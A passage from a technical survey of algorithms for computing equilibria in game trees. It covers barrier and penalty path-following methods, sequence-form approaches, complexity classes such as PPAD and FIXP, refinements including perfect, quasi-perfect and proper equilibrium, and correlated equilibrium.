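Setting the derivative to zero and clearing the fractions gives

(1 − t)p² − (1 − 2t)p − t/2 = 0

| t | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
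|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.948 | 0.995 | 1 |

At t = 0 the equation has two solutions, p = 0 and p = 1, and only the second is optimal. The path leads to p = 1 because the other solution is negative whenever t is between 0 and 1.

To move from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4, a program calculates the slope of the path, which is about −0.586. The predictor step therefore raises p by 0.0586, from 0.7071 to 0.7657. This value doesn't quite satisfy the equation at t = 0.4. One Newton step changes it to 0.7676, which is correct to four decimal places.

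In this example, t falls along the whole path. In larger games the path can turn back, so that t rises for a while before falling again.

### Barriers at every information set

Cao and Dang add a barrier at each information set, for both the actual strategy β and the auxiliary strategy β̃. In the local test, an action's probability times its shortfall from the best action must be zero. The barrier game multiplies payoffs by 1 − t and replaces the zero with a small positive number:

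β_I(c)λ_I(c) = tβ⁰_I(c) and β̃_I(c)λ̃_I(c) = tβ̃⁰_I(c)

Here β⁰ and β̃⁰ are the starting strategies, which must give every action a positive probability. At t = 1, the payoffs drop out of the conditions and the starting strategies are the only solution. As t approaches 0, the products also approach 0 and the conditions approach the original ones.

A third barrier keeps beliefs well defined. If μ⁰ is the starting belief, the equations give

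μ(h) = [(1 − t)Sᵢ(h) + tμ⁰(h)] / [(1 − t)Sᵢ(I) + t]

The denominator is positive for every t above 0, even if the other players' moves rule out reaching the information set. Cao and Dang also mix a small fixed amount of every action, scaled in proportion to t²(1 − t²), into the strategies used to calculate payoffs and beliefs. This mixture is zero at both ends of the path.

In the example game, suppose every probability starts at 1/2 and the extra mixture is negligible. Player 1's actual and auxiliary strategies at the later decision then satisfy

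(1 − t) × xr × (4y − 2) = (t/2) × [1/(1 − z) − 1/z]

(1 − t) × (4y − 2) = (t/2) × [1/(1 − z̃) − 1/z̃]

Solving these equations together with those for the other decisions gives the following path.

| t | x (A) | z (b, actual) | z̃ (b, auxiliary) | r (R) | y (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
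| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.63 | 0.997 | 0.42 | 0.998 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 |

The path ends at an equilibrium in which player 1 starts with B and player 3 responds with Y. The auxiliary strategy converges to b, the better action at the later decision, but the actual strategy still assigns probability 0.37 to a. This is because the equation for z multiplies the payoff difference by xr, the probability of reaching the decision, and x shrinks in proportion to t, so the payoff difference never outweighs the barrier.

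Cao and Dang's plots also show the two strategies ending at different values. In their matching game, two paths started from the same point. The path based on the Nash conditions ended at an equilibrium that was not subgame perfect, while the path based on the conditions for subgame perfection reached one that was.

### The quadratic penalty

Cao and Dang's second method replaces the logarithms with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting point. In the one-player example, the player maximizes

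(1 − t)p − t(p − ½)²

The solution is p = 1/(2t) until t falls to 1/2, where p reaches 1 and stays there. Unlike a barrier, the penalty lets the worse action's probability reach zero before t does, so the path has a corner at t = 1/2.

A change of variables removes the corner by giving each action a single variable v. If v is positive, the action's probability is v² and its shortfall is zero. If v is negative, the shortfall is v² and the probability is zero. For the worse action, v starts at about 0.71, passes through zero at t = 1/2 and ends at −1. The probability and shortfall both change smoothly as v passes through zero, so a program can follow v along a smooth curve.

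### Making the path smooth

Felix Browder's 1960 fixed-point theorem guarantees that a connected set of solutions links t = 1 to t = 0. Cao and Dang use a later version by Mas-Colell. But a connected set can have branches. For example, the equation u² − s² = 0 describes two lines that cross at the origin, where a program could not determine which line to follow. Replacing the zero with any other number gives two smooth curves that never meet.

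Cao and Dang apply the same idea by subtracting t(1 − t)α from their equations, where α is a list of small constants. For almost every choice of α, the solutions then form smooth curves without branches. The factor t(1 − t) is zero at t = 1 and t = 0, so the starting point and the final equations stay the same. The curve that begins at t = 1 cannot stop partway, and it cannot return to t = 1 because the solution there is unique, so it must approach t = 0.

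The system has two unknowns for each action and two for each history in an information set. The example game has eight actions and five such histories, so its system has 16 + 10 = 26 unknowns. This is fewer than the 45 in the original polynomial system because the barrier equations let us eliminate the shortfalls and best values.

### Experiments on random games

Cao and Dang programmed both methods in MATLAB and tested them on three types of random games:

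- In type A, each player moves once and sees every earlier move except the last one.
- In type B, each player moves once and sees only the last move.
- Type C repeats the pattern of type A over several rounds.

Payoffs were random whole numbers from −10 to 10, some of which were then set to zero. The tests used ten games of each size and ran on a server with two 2.5 GHz processors. A run stopped when t fell below 0.00001, and it counted as a failure if it took more than 12 hours or 100,000 iterations. The table shows averages.

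| Game | Endings | Barrier, seconds | Barrier, iterations | Penalty, seconds | Penalty, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 3 players, up to 10 actions | 200 | 157 | 112 | 2,299 | 1,365 |
| A, 3 players, up to 15 actions | 450 | 338 | 732 | 10,768 | 2,104 |
| A, 3 players, up to 20 actions | 800 | 504 | 141 | 11,129 | 6,196 |
| A, 3 players, up to 25 actions | 1,250 | 1,043 | 190 | 13,149 | 2,341 |
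| B, 4 players | 60 | 230 | 141 | 3,066 | 1,424 |
| B, 5 players | 120 | 1,619 | 320 | 19,276 | 3,745 |
| B, 6 players | 240 | 5,948 | 237 | failed | failed |
| B, 7 players | 480 | 21,856 | 255 | failed | failed |
| C, 2 players, 2 actions, 3 rounds | 64 | 469 | 164 | 5,317 | 1,364 |
| C, 2 players, 2 actions, 4 rounds | 256 | 7,645 | 283 | failed | failed |
| C, 2 players, 3 actions, 2 rounds | 81 | 2,646 | 249 | 14,743 | 1,471 |
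| C, 3 players, 2 actions, 2 rounds | 64 | 2,484 | 237 | 11,852 | 1,030 |

The barrier method solved every game and was about 5 to 32 times faster than the penalty method on the games that both solved. It needed a modest number of iterations, except in one game with 15 actions, which took 4,800. Its main drawback was the time per iteration, which in type B games rose from less than two seconds with four players to about 86 seconds with seven.

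Beliefs account for much of this growth. The seven-player game has 43 actions, but its information sets contain 223 histories, so the system has 532 unknowns. Cao and Dang conclude that the barrier method works for large games, but a game with 480 endings, fewer than the 780 in Kuhn poker with thirteen cards, took an average of six hours.

### Barrier paths in the sequence form

Hou, Cao and colleagues applied the same approach to realization plans in *A sequence-form differentiable path-following method to compute Nash equilibria* (2025). Their barrier path can start from any strategies that give every action a positive probability, and leads to a Nash equilibrium in games with any number of players. They also developed a quadratic-penalty version and a version of the linear tracing procedure, in which players first respond to fixed guesses about one another's strategies, and the players'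 actual strategies gradually replace these guesses.

*Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* compares two ways to place the barrier. One uses the logarithms of the weights of sequences that end a player's decisions, while the other uses the logarithms of the move probabilities, written as ratios of sequence weights. Neither needs beliefs or an auxiliary strategy.

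One group of test games has three players, two actions at each decision and the same information pattern as type C. When these games have six moves, their tree has the same shape as that of Cao and Dang's three-player game with two rounds.

| Method | Unknowns | Typical iterations | Typical seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier with an auxiliary strategy | 254 | 237 | 2,484 |
| Two sequence-form barriers | 96 | 166 and 178 | 21 and 23 |

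The figures are averages for Cao and Dang's method and medians for the sequence-form methods. The sequence-form programs ran on an older computer and stopped at t = 0.0001 instead of 0.00001, and the payoffs differed slightly. These differences are unlikely to explain a roughly hundredfold gap, since the number of iterations was similar. The sequence form is faster mainly because each iteration requires less computation.

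The sequence-form paths also have limits. With eight moves, the median time was about 17 minutes, and the two versions failed in 25% and 15% of the games.

For two-player games, where pivoting works, the older Lemke's algorithm in sequence form is much faster than the barrier method. Cao and Dang's two-player games with two actions have the same trees as the alternating games in the 2002 comparison by von Stengel and colleagues. Lemke's algorithm took less than a second for the smaller of these trees and about 50 seconds for the larger, on a far slower computer. The barrier method took about eight minutes for the smaller tree and two hours for the larger.

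### Enabling strategies

Srihari Govindan and Robert Wilson developed another method for any number of players. It relies on the shape of the set of all games and their equilibria. A one-player example illustrates this shape. Suppose two actions are equally good, except that the first carries a bonus g, and let p be the probability of choosing it. Then p must be 0 if g is negative and 1 if g is positive, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 if g is 0.

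The optimal pairs (g, p) form a single step, and each point on it has a different value of g + p, so the step is a bent copy of a straight line. Kohlberg and Mertens proved in 1986 that the equilibria of normal-form games, paired with the payoffs that produce them, likewise form a continuously bent copy of the space of payoffs. A program can therefore add bonuses large enough to make the equilibrium obvious, then follow a path of equilibria as it removes them.

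In *Structure theorems for game trees* (2002), Govindan and Wilson showed that the corresponding result fails for the equilibrium outcomes of game trees. They recovered a version of it by perturbing the strategies so that every path in the tree has positive probability. Their method uses enabling strategies, which Hou and colleagues note are closely related to sequence-form strategies. The resulting path is only piecewise smooth, with corners like those of the step.

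### Agent quantal response equilibrium

A method based on quantal response is a better counterexample than Govindan and Wilson's method to Cao and Dang's claim that no earlier general method avoided both the normal form and the sequence form. Govindan and Wilson's method doesn't clearly contradict the claim, because its enabling strategies are so close to the sequence form's realization plans.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced agent quantal response equilibrium in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Players choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes, and they expect the same of one another. In the logit version, the probability of action c at information set I is

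β_I(c) = e^(ρV_I(c)) / Σ_d e^(ρV_I(d))

The sum runs over all actions d at I, and V_I(c) is the expected payoff from c once play reaches I, given how everyone actually plays afterward. The number ρ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. At ρ = 0 they choose all actions equally often, and as ρ grows they increasingly choose the best ones. In the one-player example, p is 0.5 at ρ = 0, about 0.73 at ρ = 1 and about 0.993 at ρ = 5.

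Turocy (2010) turned this into a path-following algorithm in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*. The limit of any convergent sequence of these equilibria is a sequential equilibrium, and therefore a Nash equilibrium. Turocy works with the logarithms of the probabilities, which makes very small values manageable. For example, a probability of e⁻⁵⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻²², but its logarithm is −50.

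Although the definition refers to the agent normal form, the calculation doesn't require its payoff table. Every action has positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines all beliefs and the tree gives every V_I(c) directly. The method therefore avoids the normal form, the sequence form and Cao and Dang's auxiliary strategy. Turocy described it as numerically feasible and practical 15 years before Hou and colleagues published their sequence-form barrier path. Turocy's paper appeared in the same journal issue as the survey of path-following methods that Cao and Dang recommend.

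Cao and Dang's claim is therefore too broad. Their method does differ in which equilibria it can reach. In the example game, the logit equation for player 1's later decision is

z/(1 − z) = e^(ρ(4y − 2))

The equation doesn't contain x, so player 1 moves toward b whenever y stays above 1/2, even if play rarely reaches the decision. None of the equilibria with B and Y is sequential, so a convergent logit path cannot end at one of them, although the barrier path above does. For someone who needs just one Nash equilibrium, this restriction is an advantage because it rules out unreasonable plans at unreached information sets.

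### PPAD and FIXP

No known path method is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in polynomial time. Nash's theorem shows that an equilibrium always exists, so asking whether a solution exists, as is usual for NP problems, doesn't capture the difficulty of finding one. Complexity theorists use other classes for problems that always have a solution.

PPAD, which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994, is the class of problems that can be efficiently converted into one called End of the Line. This problem uses a network whose points are the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. Each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out, and a short program gives the neighbors of any point. Given a starting point with an outgoing arrow but no incoming one, the task is to find another point where a line begins or ends. Such a point must exist because the line from the starting point has to stop somewhere.

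Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game given as a payoff table is PPAD-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in PPAD. The problem is at least as hard for game trees, since any table can be turned into a tree in which player 2 moves without seeing player 1's choice. It is no harder, because Lemke's algorithm on the sequence form follows a line of the kind that PPAD requires.

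With three or more players, an equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, which a program cannot write exactly as fractions. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP for such problems. A problem is in FIXP if it reduces efficiently to finding a fixed point of a function built from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximums and minimums. Computing an exact equilibrium with three or more players is FIXP-complete.

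A computer can only approximate such an equilibrium, and there are two ways to define a good approximation:

- No player can gain more than a small amount by deviating. Finding such a profile is PPAD-complete.
- Every probability is close to its value in some exact equilibrium. This problem is complete for FIXPₐ, the approximation version of FIXP, and is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number.

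A strategy can lose very little and still be far from an equilibrium. If one action has a payoff of 1 and another has a payoff of 0.999999, a player who always chooses the second loses only a millionth, but their strategy is as far as possible from the equilibrium. A barrier path that starts at p = 1/2 and stops at t = 0.00001 would give the better action a probability of only about 0.52.

Etessami showed that the class FIXPₐ contains the problems of computing Nash and sequential equilibria of game trees. Hansen and Lund proved in *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) that the same holds for quasi-proper equilibria, which are stricter still.

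### Long paths and missed equilibria

A path can be exponentially long because each step uses only local information. In End of the Line, the line from the starting point may pass through a large share of the 2ⁿ points before it stops. The Lemke–Howson algorithm also follows exponentially long paths in some specially constructed games. A smooth path can have the same problem if it turns back many times.

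Finding the equilibrium at the end of a particular path can also be harder than finding just any equilibrium. As *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains, finding the other end of the line that begins at the given starting point is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including all of NP.

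Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that it is PSPACE-complete to find the equilibrium that the linear tracing procedure selects, or any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson algorithm can reach. They suggest that the same holds for path methods in general. These are worst-case results, and Cao and Dang found no sign of exponentially long paths in their random games.

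Even a short path leads to only one equilibrium. In the example game, the barrier path that starts with equal probabilities ends with B and Y. The equilibrium in which all three players randomize lies on a separate curve that never reaches t = 1, so a program that starts at t = 1 cannot find that curve. Both ends of the curve are at t = 0, and it connects this equilibrium to a second equilibrium with B and Y, where r is about 0.56 and z is about 0.79.

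A different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. If A, a, L and N each start with probability 0.95, the barrier path ends with player 1 opening with A, player 2 choosing L, and y at about 0.06. But trying many starting points doesn't guarantee finding every equilibrium, and we can't tell from a path how many have been missed.

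## Equilibrium concepts defined on the normal form

Expected payoffs depend on a mixed strategy only through its sequence weights, so those weights are enough to find a Nash equilibrium. Several other equilibrium concepts are defined using the probabilities of individual plans or a ranking of all plans from best to worst. A sequence-based method can compute such an equilibrium only if the condition on plans can be replaced by a condition on sequences that gives the same equilibria.

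### Normal-form perfect equilibrium

Selten's perfect equilibrium excludes strategies that are optimal only if nobody makes a mistake. In an ε-perfect profile, every reduced plan has positive probability, but any that isn't a best response to the other players' strategies has probability at most ε. A normal-form perfect equilibrium is a limit of such profiles as ε goes to zero.

In the example game, this removes some of the equilibria in which player 1 opens with A and player 2 ends the game with L. Nash equilibrium does not restrict z in these equilibria, but if player 2 sometimes plays R by mistake, player 1 gets 2 from a and at most 4/3 from b, so player 1 must plan a.

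All the equilibria with B and Y survive. When r is below 2/3, Aa and Ab are both mistakes, and the definition doesn't restrict their relative frequency. Player 2 does better with L than with R if player 1 chooses Aa half as often as Ab, and is indifferent if player 1 chooses Aa about a third as often.

To state the condition for sequences, let M(σ) be the highest expected payoff a player can get from a strategy that gives the sequence σ weight 1, with the other players' strategies fixed. In the randomized equilibrium of the example game, M(A), M(B) and M(Ab) are all 9/4, and M(Aa) is 13/8. In their paper on proper equilibrium, Hou and colleagues prove that an equivalent condition is that every sequence has positive weight, and has weight at most ε if some other sequence has a higher M.

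The proof uses the fact that a plan is a best response exactly when all its sequences have the highest M. A sequence's weight is the total probability of the plans that contain it, so an inferior sequence has a small weight if and only if every plan containing it has a low probability.

In two-player games, von Stengel and colleagues' version of Lemke's algorithm finds a normal-form perfect equilibrium if it starts from strategies that give every sequence positive weight. Along its piecewise linear path, inferior plans get probability only from the starting strategy, which has weight z₀. Every point on the path is therefore ε-perfect with ε = z₀, and the path ends where z₀ reaches zero.

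In Guess-the-Ace, for example, suppose player 1 offers the $1,000 half the time in the starting strategy. Until the path ends, player 1 makes the offer with probability at least z₀/2. Guessing that the top card is the ace of spades would then earn player 2 about $19 on average, and guessing that it isn't would earn about $981. At the end of the path, player 2's strategy is therefore to guess that it isn't, even though player 1 no longer makes the offer.

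In 2025, Hou, Cao and colleagues extended the method to games with three or more players, where the path curves. They set minimum weights for the sequences that end a player's decisions, and the realization-plan equations then determine the minimums for earlier sequences. In the example game, minimums of 0.01 for both Aa and Ab imply a minimum of 0.02 for A. As these minimums shrink to zero, a smooth path leads to a normal-form perfect equilibrium.

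### Quasi-perfect equilibrium

Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in 1984, differs from normal-form perfection in requiring players to choose sensibly even at decisions they reach only through their own mistakes. Whenever play reaches an information set, the player may take an inferior action with probability at most ε. When comparing actions, players allow for mistakes by others but assume they will make none themselves later.

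Miltersen and Sørensen compute such an equilibrium for two players by requiring each sequence of k actions in the sequence form to have weight at least εᵏ. The three-player example shows why the powers matter. Suppose player 3 usually chooses Y and player 1 wants to open with B. Player 1 then gives A its minimum weight, ε. Since b is better than a, Aa gets its minimum, ε², and Ab gets the remaining ε − ε². Hence z = (ε − ε²)/ε = 1 − ε, so player 1 almost always chooses b after opening with A by mistake. Player 2 then prefers R, which makes A the better opening and rules out the equilibria with B and Y.

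If Aa and Ab both had a minimum weight of ε instead, z would be 1/2. L would then be better for player 2, and player 1 would stay with B.

Any particular number for ε would give only an approximation, so Miltersen and Sørensen treat ε as a symbol. Lemke's algorithm then works with polynomials in ε. It compares their constant terms first, then the coefficients of ε, then those of ε², which gives the correct order for every sufficiently small ε.

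This method can reach only some quasi-perfect equilibria because it fixes the relative sizes of the mistakes. Nicola Gatti and colleagues characterized all quasi-perfect equilibria in 2020, for any number of players. Hou and colleagues propose a condition based on M in an appendix, but it appears too weak. It limits the weight of the whole sequence σc to ε, when it should limit the share of σ's weight that goes to the action c. As written, it is equivalent to their condition for normal-form perfection, so the equilibria with B and Y satisfy it.

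Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players. For three or more players, Etessami proved that approximating one is FIXPₐ-complete, as is approximating a Nash equilibrium. Every quasi-perfect equilibrium is also normal-form perfect, so any method that finds a quasi-perfect equilibrium also finds a normal-form perfect one.

In Selten's version for game trees, extensive-form perfect equilibrium, players also allow for their own later mistakes. Jean-François Mertens showed in 1995 that some games have no equilibrium that is both extensive-form perfect and normal-form perfect.

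### Proper equilibrium

Roger Myerson introduced proper equilibrium in 1978 on the assumption that players make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. In an ε-proper profile, every plan has positive probability. If one of a player's plans has a lower expected payoff than another, its probability is at most ε times the other's. A proper equilibrium is a limit of ε-proper profiles as ε goes to zero.

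This rules out the equilibria with B and Y. If player 2 sometimes plays R and player 3 usually plays Y, player 1 loses less by playing Ab than Aa. Aa must then be much rarer than Ab, so player 2 expects b and prefers R. The argument uses only the payoff table, so it also works in the changed tree where player 1 chooses among B, Aa and Ab at the start. Van Damme proved that a proper equilibrium of a table gives a quasi-perfect equilibrium in every tree with that table. This supports Kohlberg and Mertens's case for the reduced normal form.

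Proper equilibrium is also stricter than quasi-perfect equilibrium. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* with Miltersen and Sørensen's game "matching pennies on Christmas day". Player 1 secretly picks heads or tails and may give player 2 a dollar. Player 2 sees whether there is a gift, then guesses the pick and wins a dollar from player 1 if the guess is right.

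In one quasi-perfect equilibrium, player 1 never gives the gift, but player 2 would always guess heads after receiving one. That guess is optimal if player 1's mistaken gifts usually come with heads. But against this guess, a gift costs player 1 $2 with heads and only $1 with tails. Proper equilibrium requires the cheaper mistake to be more common, so player 2 should guess tails. The only proper equilibrium has player 2 guess heads and tails equally often whether or not there is a gift.

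The relative losses from different mistakes can even determine a player's exact probabilities. In a game from Hou and colleagues, player 1 first chooses C or E, and player 2 chooses l or r without seeing that choice. E ends the game and gives player 1 a payoff of 0 against l and 6 against r. After C, player 1 sees player 2's choice and picks between payoffs of 2 and 4 if it was l, or 1 and 5 if it was r. Player 2 gets 2 unless player 1 picks the lower payoff after C, in which case player 2 gets 0 after l and 1 after r.

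Let p be the probability that player 2 chooses l. If player 1 plans to open with C and then take the better actions, a mistake after l lowers player 1's expected payoff by 2p, and a mistake after r lowers it by 4(1 − p). When p is above 2/3, the mistake after l is worse and therefore rarer, so player 2 should always choose l. When p is below 2/3, player 2 should always choose r, and player 1 would switch to E. At p = 2/3 the two mistakes are equally bad, and they can occur at frequencies that make player 2 indifferent. A proper equilibrium in which player 1 opens with C therefore has p = 1 or p = 2/3, whereas normal-form perfection allows every p from 1/5 to 1.

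### Ranking sequences instead of plans

The standard construction, by Kohlberg and Mertens, ranks all plans from best to worst and makes their probabilities proportional to successive powers of ε. A tree can have exponentially many plans, and there is probably no efficient way to compute the resulting sequence weights. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding even the leading power of ε in a single weight is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP.

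Suppose a player has four parallel yes-or-no decisions, where saying yes lowers the player's payoff by 3.5, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The best plan with a yes at the first decision loses 3.5. Five plans lose less: the plan with no yes, the three plans with a single yes at one of the other decisions, and the plan with a yes at both the second and third. The weight of the first yes is therefore about ε⁵. With thirty decisions, finding the exponent could require counting up to half a billion plans.

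Zhang and colleagues and Hou and colleagues independently found the same way around this in 2026. It gives every sequence positive weight and requires

w(σ) ≤ ε × w(σ′) whenever M(σ) < M(σ′)

The limits of profiles that satisfy this condition are exactly the realization plans of proper equilibria. Only the sequences need ranking, and a backward calculation on the tree gives M for each.

The condition works because many mixed strategies have the same sequence weights. Suppose a player has two parallel decisions and says yes with probability 0.01 at the first and 0.0001 at the second, where yes reduces the player's payoff more. One mixed strategy with these weights never says yes twice, but an ε-proper strategy must give every plan positive probability. The following change does this without affecting either weight.

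| Plan | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No at both | 0.9899 | 0.989901 |
| Yes only at the first | 0.01 | 0.009999 |
| Yes only at the second | 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| Yes at both | 0 | 0.000001 |

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues use such changes to put all of the exponentially many plans in the right order. Their algorithm does not have to compute this order.

They then showed that computing a proper equilibrium of a game tree is PPAD-complete for two players and FIXPₐ-complete for three or more, the same complexity as for Nash equilibrium. This settled a question that had been open for almost two decades. For two-player zero-sum games, their approach gives a polynomial-time algorithm, though Miltersen and Sørensen had already found one by another method.

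The probabilities in an ε-proper profile can be too small to write down. With ten parallel decisions where yes lowers the payoff by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the yes that lowers it by 512 must have a probability below 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ even when ε = 1/2. Each additional decision roughly doubles the number of digits. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in the two-player case by solving the condition on sequences for a moderately small ε. They record which inequalities hold with equality in that solution, then set ε to zero in the same equations to get the limit.

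### Why polytope games are harder

In a polytope game, linear constraints describe each player's set of strategies, and the pure strategies are the corners of that set. Extensive-form games are a special case, with realization plans as the strategies. For most equilibrium concepts, computing an equilibrium is equally hard in both kinds of game, but Zhang and colleagues proved that computing a proper equilibrium of a polytope game is NP-hard, even with two players who always receive the same payoff.

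Their proof encodes the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Player 1's corners include every equal split and one extra corner that ranks just below them. Player 1's most common mistake is therefore an equal split if one exists and the extra corner otherwise. Which of player 2's two actions is better depends on which case holds, so player 2's action in a proper equilibrium reveals whether the numbers can be split equally.

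### Paths to a proper equilibrium

Hou and colleagues compute proper equilibria by setting minimums for the total weight of certain sets of sequences. With three actions at a single decision, for example, each action might need a probability of at least 0.0001, and any two together at least 0.0101. The player's best response is then to give 0.0001 to the worst action, 0.01 to the next and the rest to the best. The minimums don't depend on which actions are better, so they can be set before the actions are ranked. Hou and colleagues proved that the limits of the equilibria of such constrained games, as the minimums shrink, are exactly the proper equilibria.

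They use either a logarithmic or an entropy barrier to follow a smooth path to the limit. The table shows median times for 20 random games of each size, all from a family in which players don't see the latest move.

| Players | Moves | Actions per decision | Unknowns | Logarithmic, seconds | Entropy, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 21 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 121 | 11.4 | 18.7 |
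| 3 | 4 | 2 | 117 | 15.4 | 26.3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 360 | 147.5 | 327.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 522 | 1,560.9 | 2,516.1 |

The logarithmic version solved all these games, and the entropy version failed on one. In a second family, the entropy version failed on every game of the two largest sizes, while the logarithmic version failed on 5%.

The largest trees in the table have only 27 endings, but the times rise quickly because the tested systems have an unknown for every set of sequences with a minimum, and parallel information sets make the number of such sets grow exponentially. In the three-player games with three moves, player 3 has 27 plans but 342 such sets, so this part of the system is larger than the list of plans it is meant to avoid. Hou and colleagues also give an equivalent description of polynomial size, but the numbers of unknowns they report match those of the longer description.

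They also traced paths for a three-player game that Selten published in 1975. These paths end at the same probabilities as the randomized equilibrium of the example game. The equilibria with A, a and L are also proper, so properness still leaves more than one solution.

### Logistic quantal response over plans

A logistic quantal response equilibrium of the normal form applies the logit formula of the agent version to whole plans. The probability of plan s is

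p(s) = e^(ρu(s)) / Σ e^(ρu(s′))

where the sum runs over all of the player's plans and u(s) is the expected payoff of s against the other players' strategies. Player 1's later choice in the example game then satisfies

z/(1 − z) = e^(ρr(4y − 2))

The exponent contains r, which does not appear in the agent version, because in a plan's payoff the later decision is weighted by the probability that player 2 lets play reach it.

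The mixed strategy given by the formula for p(s) maximizes the player's expected payoff plus 1/ρ times the strategy's entropy, −Σ p(s) ln p(s). The entropy measures how evenly the strategy spreads probability over the plans. In their 2026 paper on selecting normal-form perfect equilibria, Hou and colleagues rewrite this entropy in terms of sequence weights in two steps.

If a player randomizes independently at each information set, the probability of a plan is the product of its move probabilities. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and the entropy becomes

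−Σₕ Σ_c w(σₕc) ln[w(σₕc)/w(σₕ)]

This adds up the entropy of the choice at each information set h, weighted by the probability that the player's own moves lead there. We can assume independence because, among all mixed strategies with the same realization plan, the independent one has the highest entropy.

Splitting the logarithm of the ratio then gives

−Σ_σ [1 − k(σ)] w(σ) ln w(σ)

where k(σ) is the number of the player's information sets that immediately follow σ. In the example game, k(A) = 1, so the term for A disappears. The remaining terms, for B, Aa and Ab, are the entropy over player 1's three reduced plans. When x and z are both 1/2, all these formulas give about 1.04.

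As ρ grows, the solutions approach Nash equilibria, but the limits may not be normal-form perfect. Suppose the solutions approach an equilibrium with A and L. The probability r then shrinks exponentially as ρ grows, so ρr goes to zero and z approaches 1/2. But normal-form perfection requires player 1 to plan a.

An earlier variant by Cao and colleagues corrects this by having players evaluate their plans as if the others made extra mistakes. These mistakes vanish slowly enough, relative to the growth of ρ, that player 1 comes to choose a. Hou and colleagues express this variant in sequence form and follow a smooth path to a normal-form perfect equilibrium. They compare both of their entropy formulas with the original normal-form method on 20 random three-player games of each size.

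| Moves | Actions per decision | First formula, median seconds | Second formula, median seconds | Normal form, median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 340.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 34.1 | 39.4 | failed |
| 7 | 2 | 226.5 | 574.1 | failed |
| 8 | 2 | 1,753.0 | mostly failed | failed |
| 4 | 3 | 22.9 | 23.8 | failed |
| 4 | 4 | 195.1 | 340.5 | failed |

The sequence form was about 42 times faster at the only size the normal-form method could solve. Each normal-form iteration took about a second, compared with about 0.04 seconds in sequence form, even though the normal form had slightly fewer unknowns at that size.

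The sequence-form versions also have limits. With eight moves, the first formula failed on 45% of the games and the second on 95%. In a family of four-player games with a different structure, both formulas solved most games with up to 50 moves, and the normal-form method solved none.

### Normal-form correlated equilibrium

In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator helps the players coordinate. The mediator draws a combination of plans from a distribution that everyone knows, then privately tells each player their own plan. If D(s, t) is the probability that player i is told s and the others are told t, the distribution is a normal-form correlated equilibrium if

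Σₜ D(s, t)[uᵢ(s′, t) − uᵢ(s, t)] ≤ 0

for every player i, every recommended plan s and every alternative s′. In other words, no player can gain by replacing the plan they are told, given what it reveals about the others' plans.

In the example game, the mediator could flip a fair coin and recommend B, L and Y after heads, and Aa, L and N after tails. After heads, player 1 earns 3 from B and would earn 1 from A. After tails, player 1 earns 1 from Aa and would earn 0 from B. Players 2 and 3 can't gain by deviating either. The expected payoffs are 2, 3/2 and 3/2. If the players chose their strategies independently, they couldn't match player 1's opening to player 3's reply in this way.

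When the payoff table is small enough to write out, a linear program finds a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time. For a game tree, the program can have exponentially many variables and constraints. In 2008, Bernhard von Stengel and Françoise Forges proposed the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator recommends each move only when the player reaches the decision. Players then know less about the rest of the plan when they consider deviating, so the mediator has fewer profitable deviations to prevent. Wan Huang and von Stengel showed the same year that such an equilibrium can be found in polynomial time.

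No polynomial-time algorithm is known for the normal-form version, but Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, proved in November that finding one is in PPAD for any number of players. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium in behavioral strategies. This is the only step that needs the power of PPAD.
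2. Convert each player's strategy into a mixed strategy with few plans, using a refinement of Koller and Megiddo's construction.
3. Combine these mixed strategies one player at a time. After each player, use linear programming to discard unnecessary combinations of plans without changing what anyone could gain by deviating.
4. Use another linear program to find exact probabilities for the remaining combinations.

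The last step works because, for a given list of combinations, the smallest possible gain from deviating is either zero or above a threshold that depends on the numbers in the game. If the approximation in the first step is accurate enough to bring the gain below that threshold, an exact equilibrium exists on the same list. Its probabilities are rational, even in games with three or more players whose Nash equilibria are all irrational.

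Let dᵢ be the sum, over player i's information sets, of the number of actions minus one. The equilibrium then uses at most

1 + Σᵢ dᵢ(dᵢ + 1)

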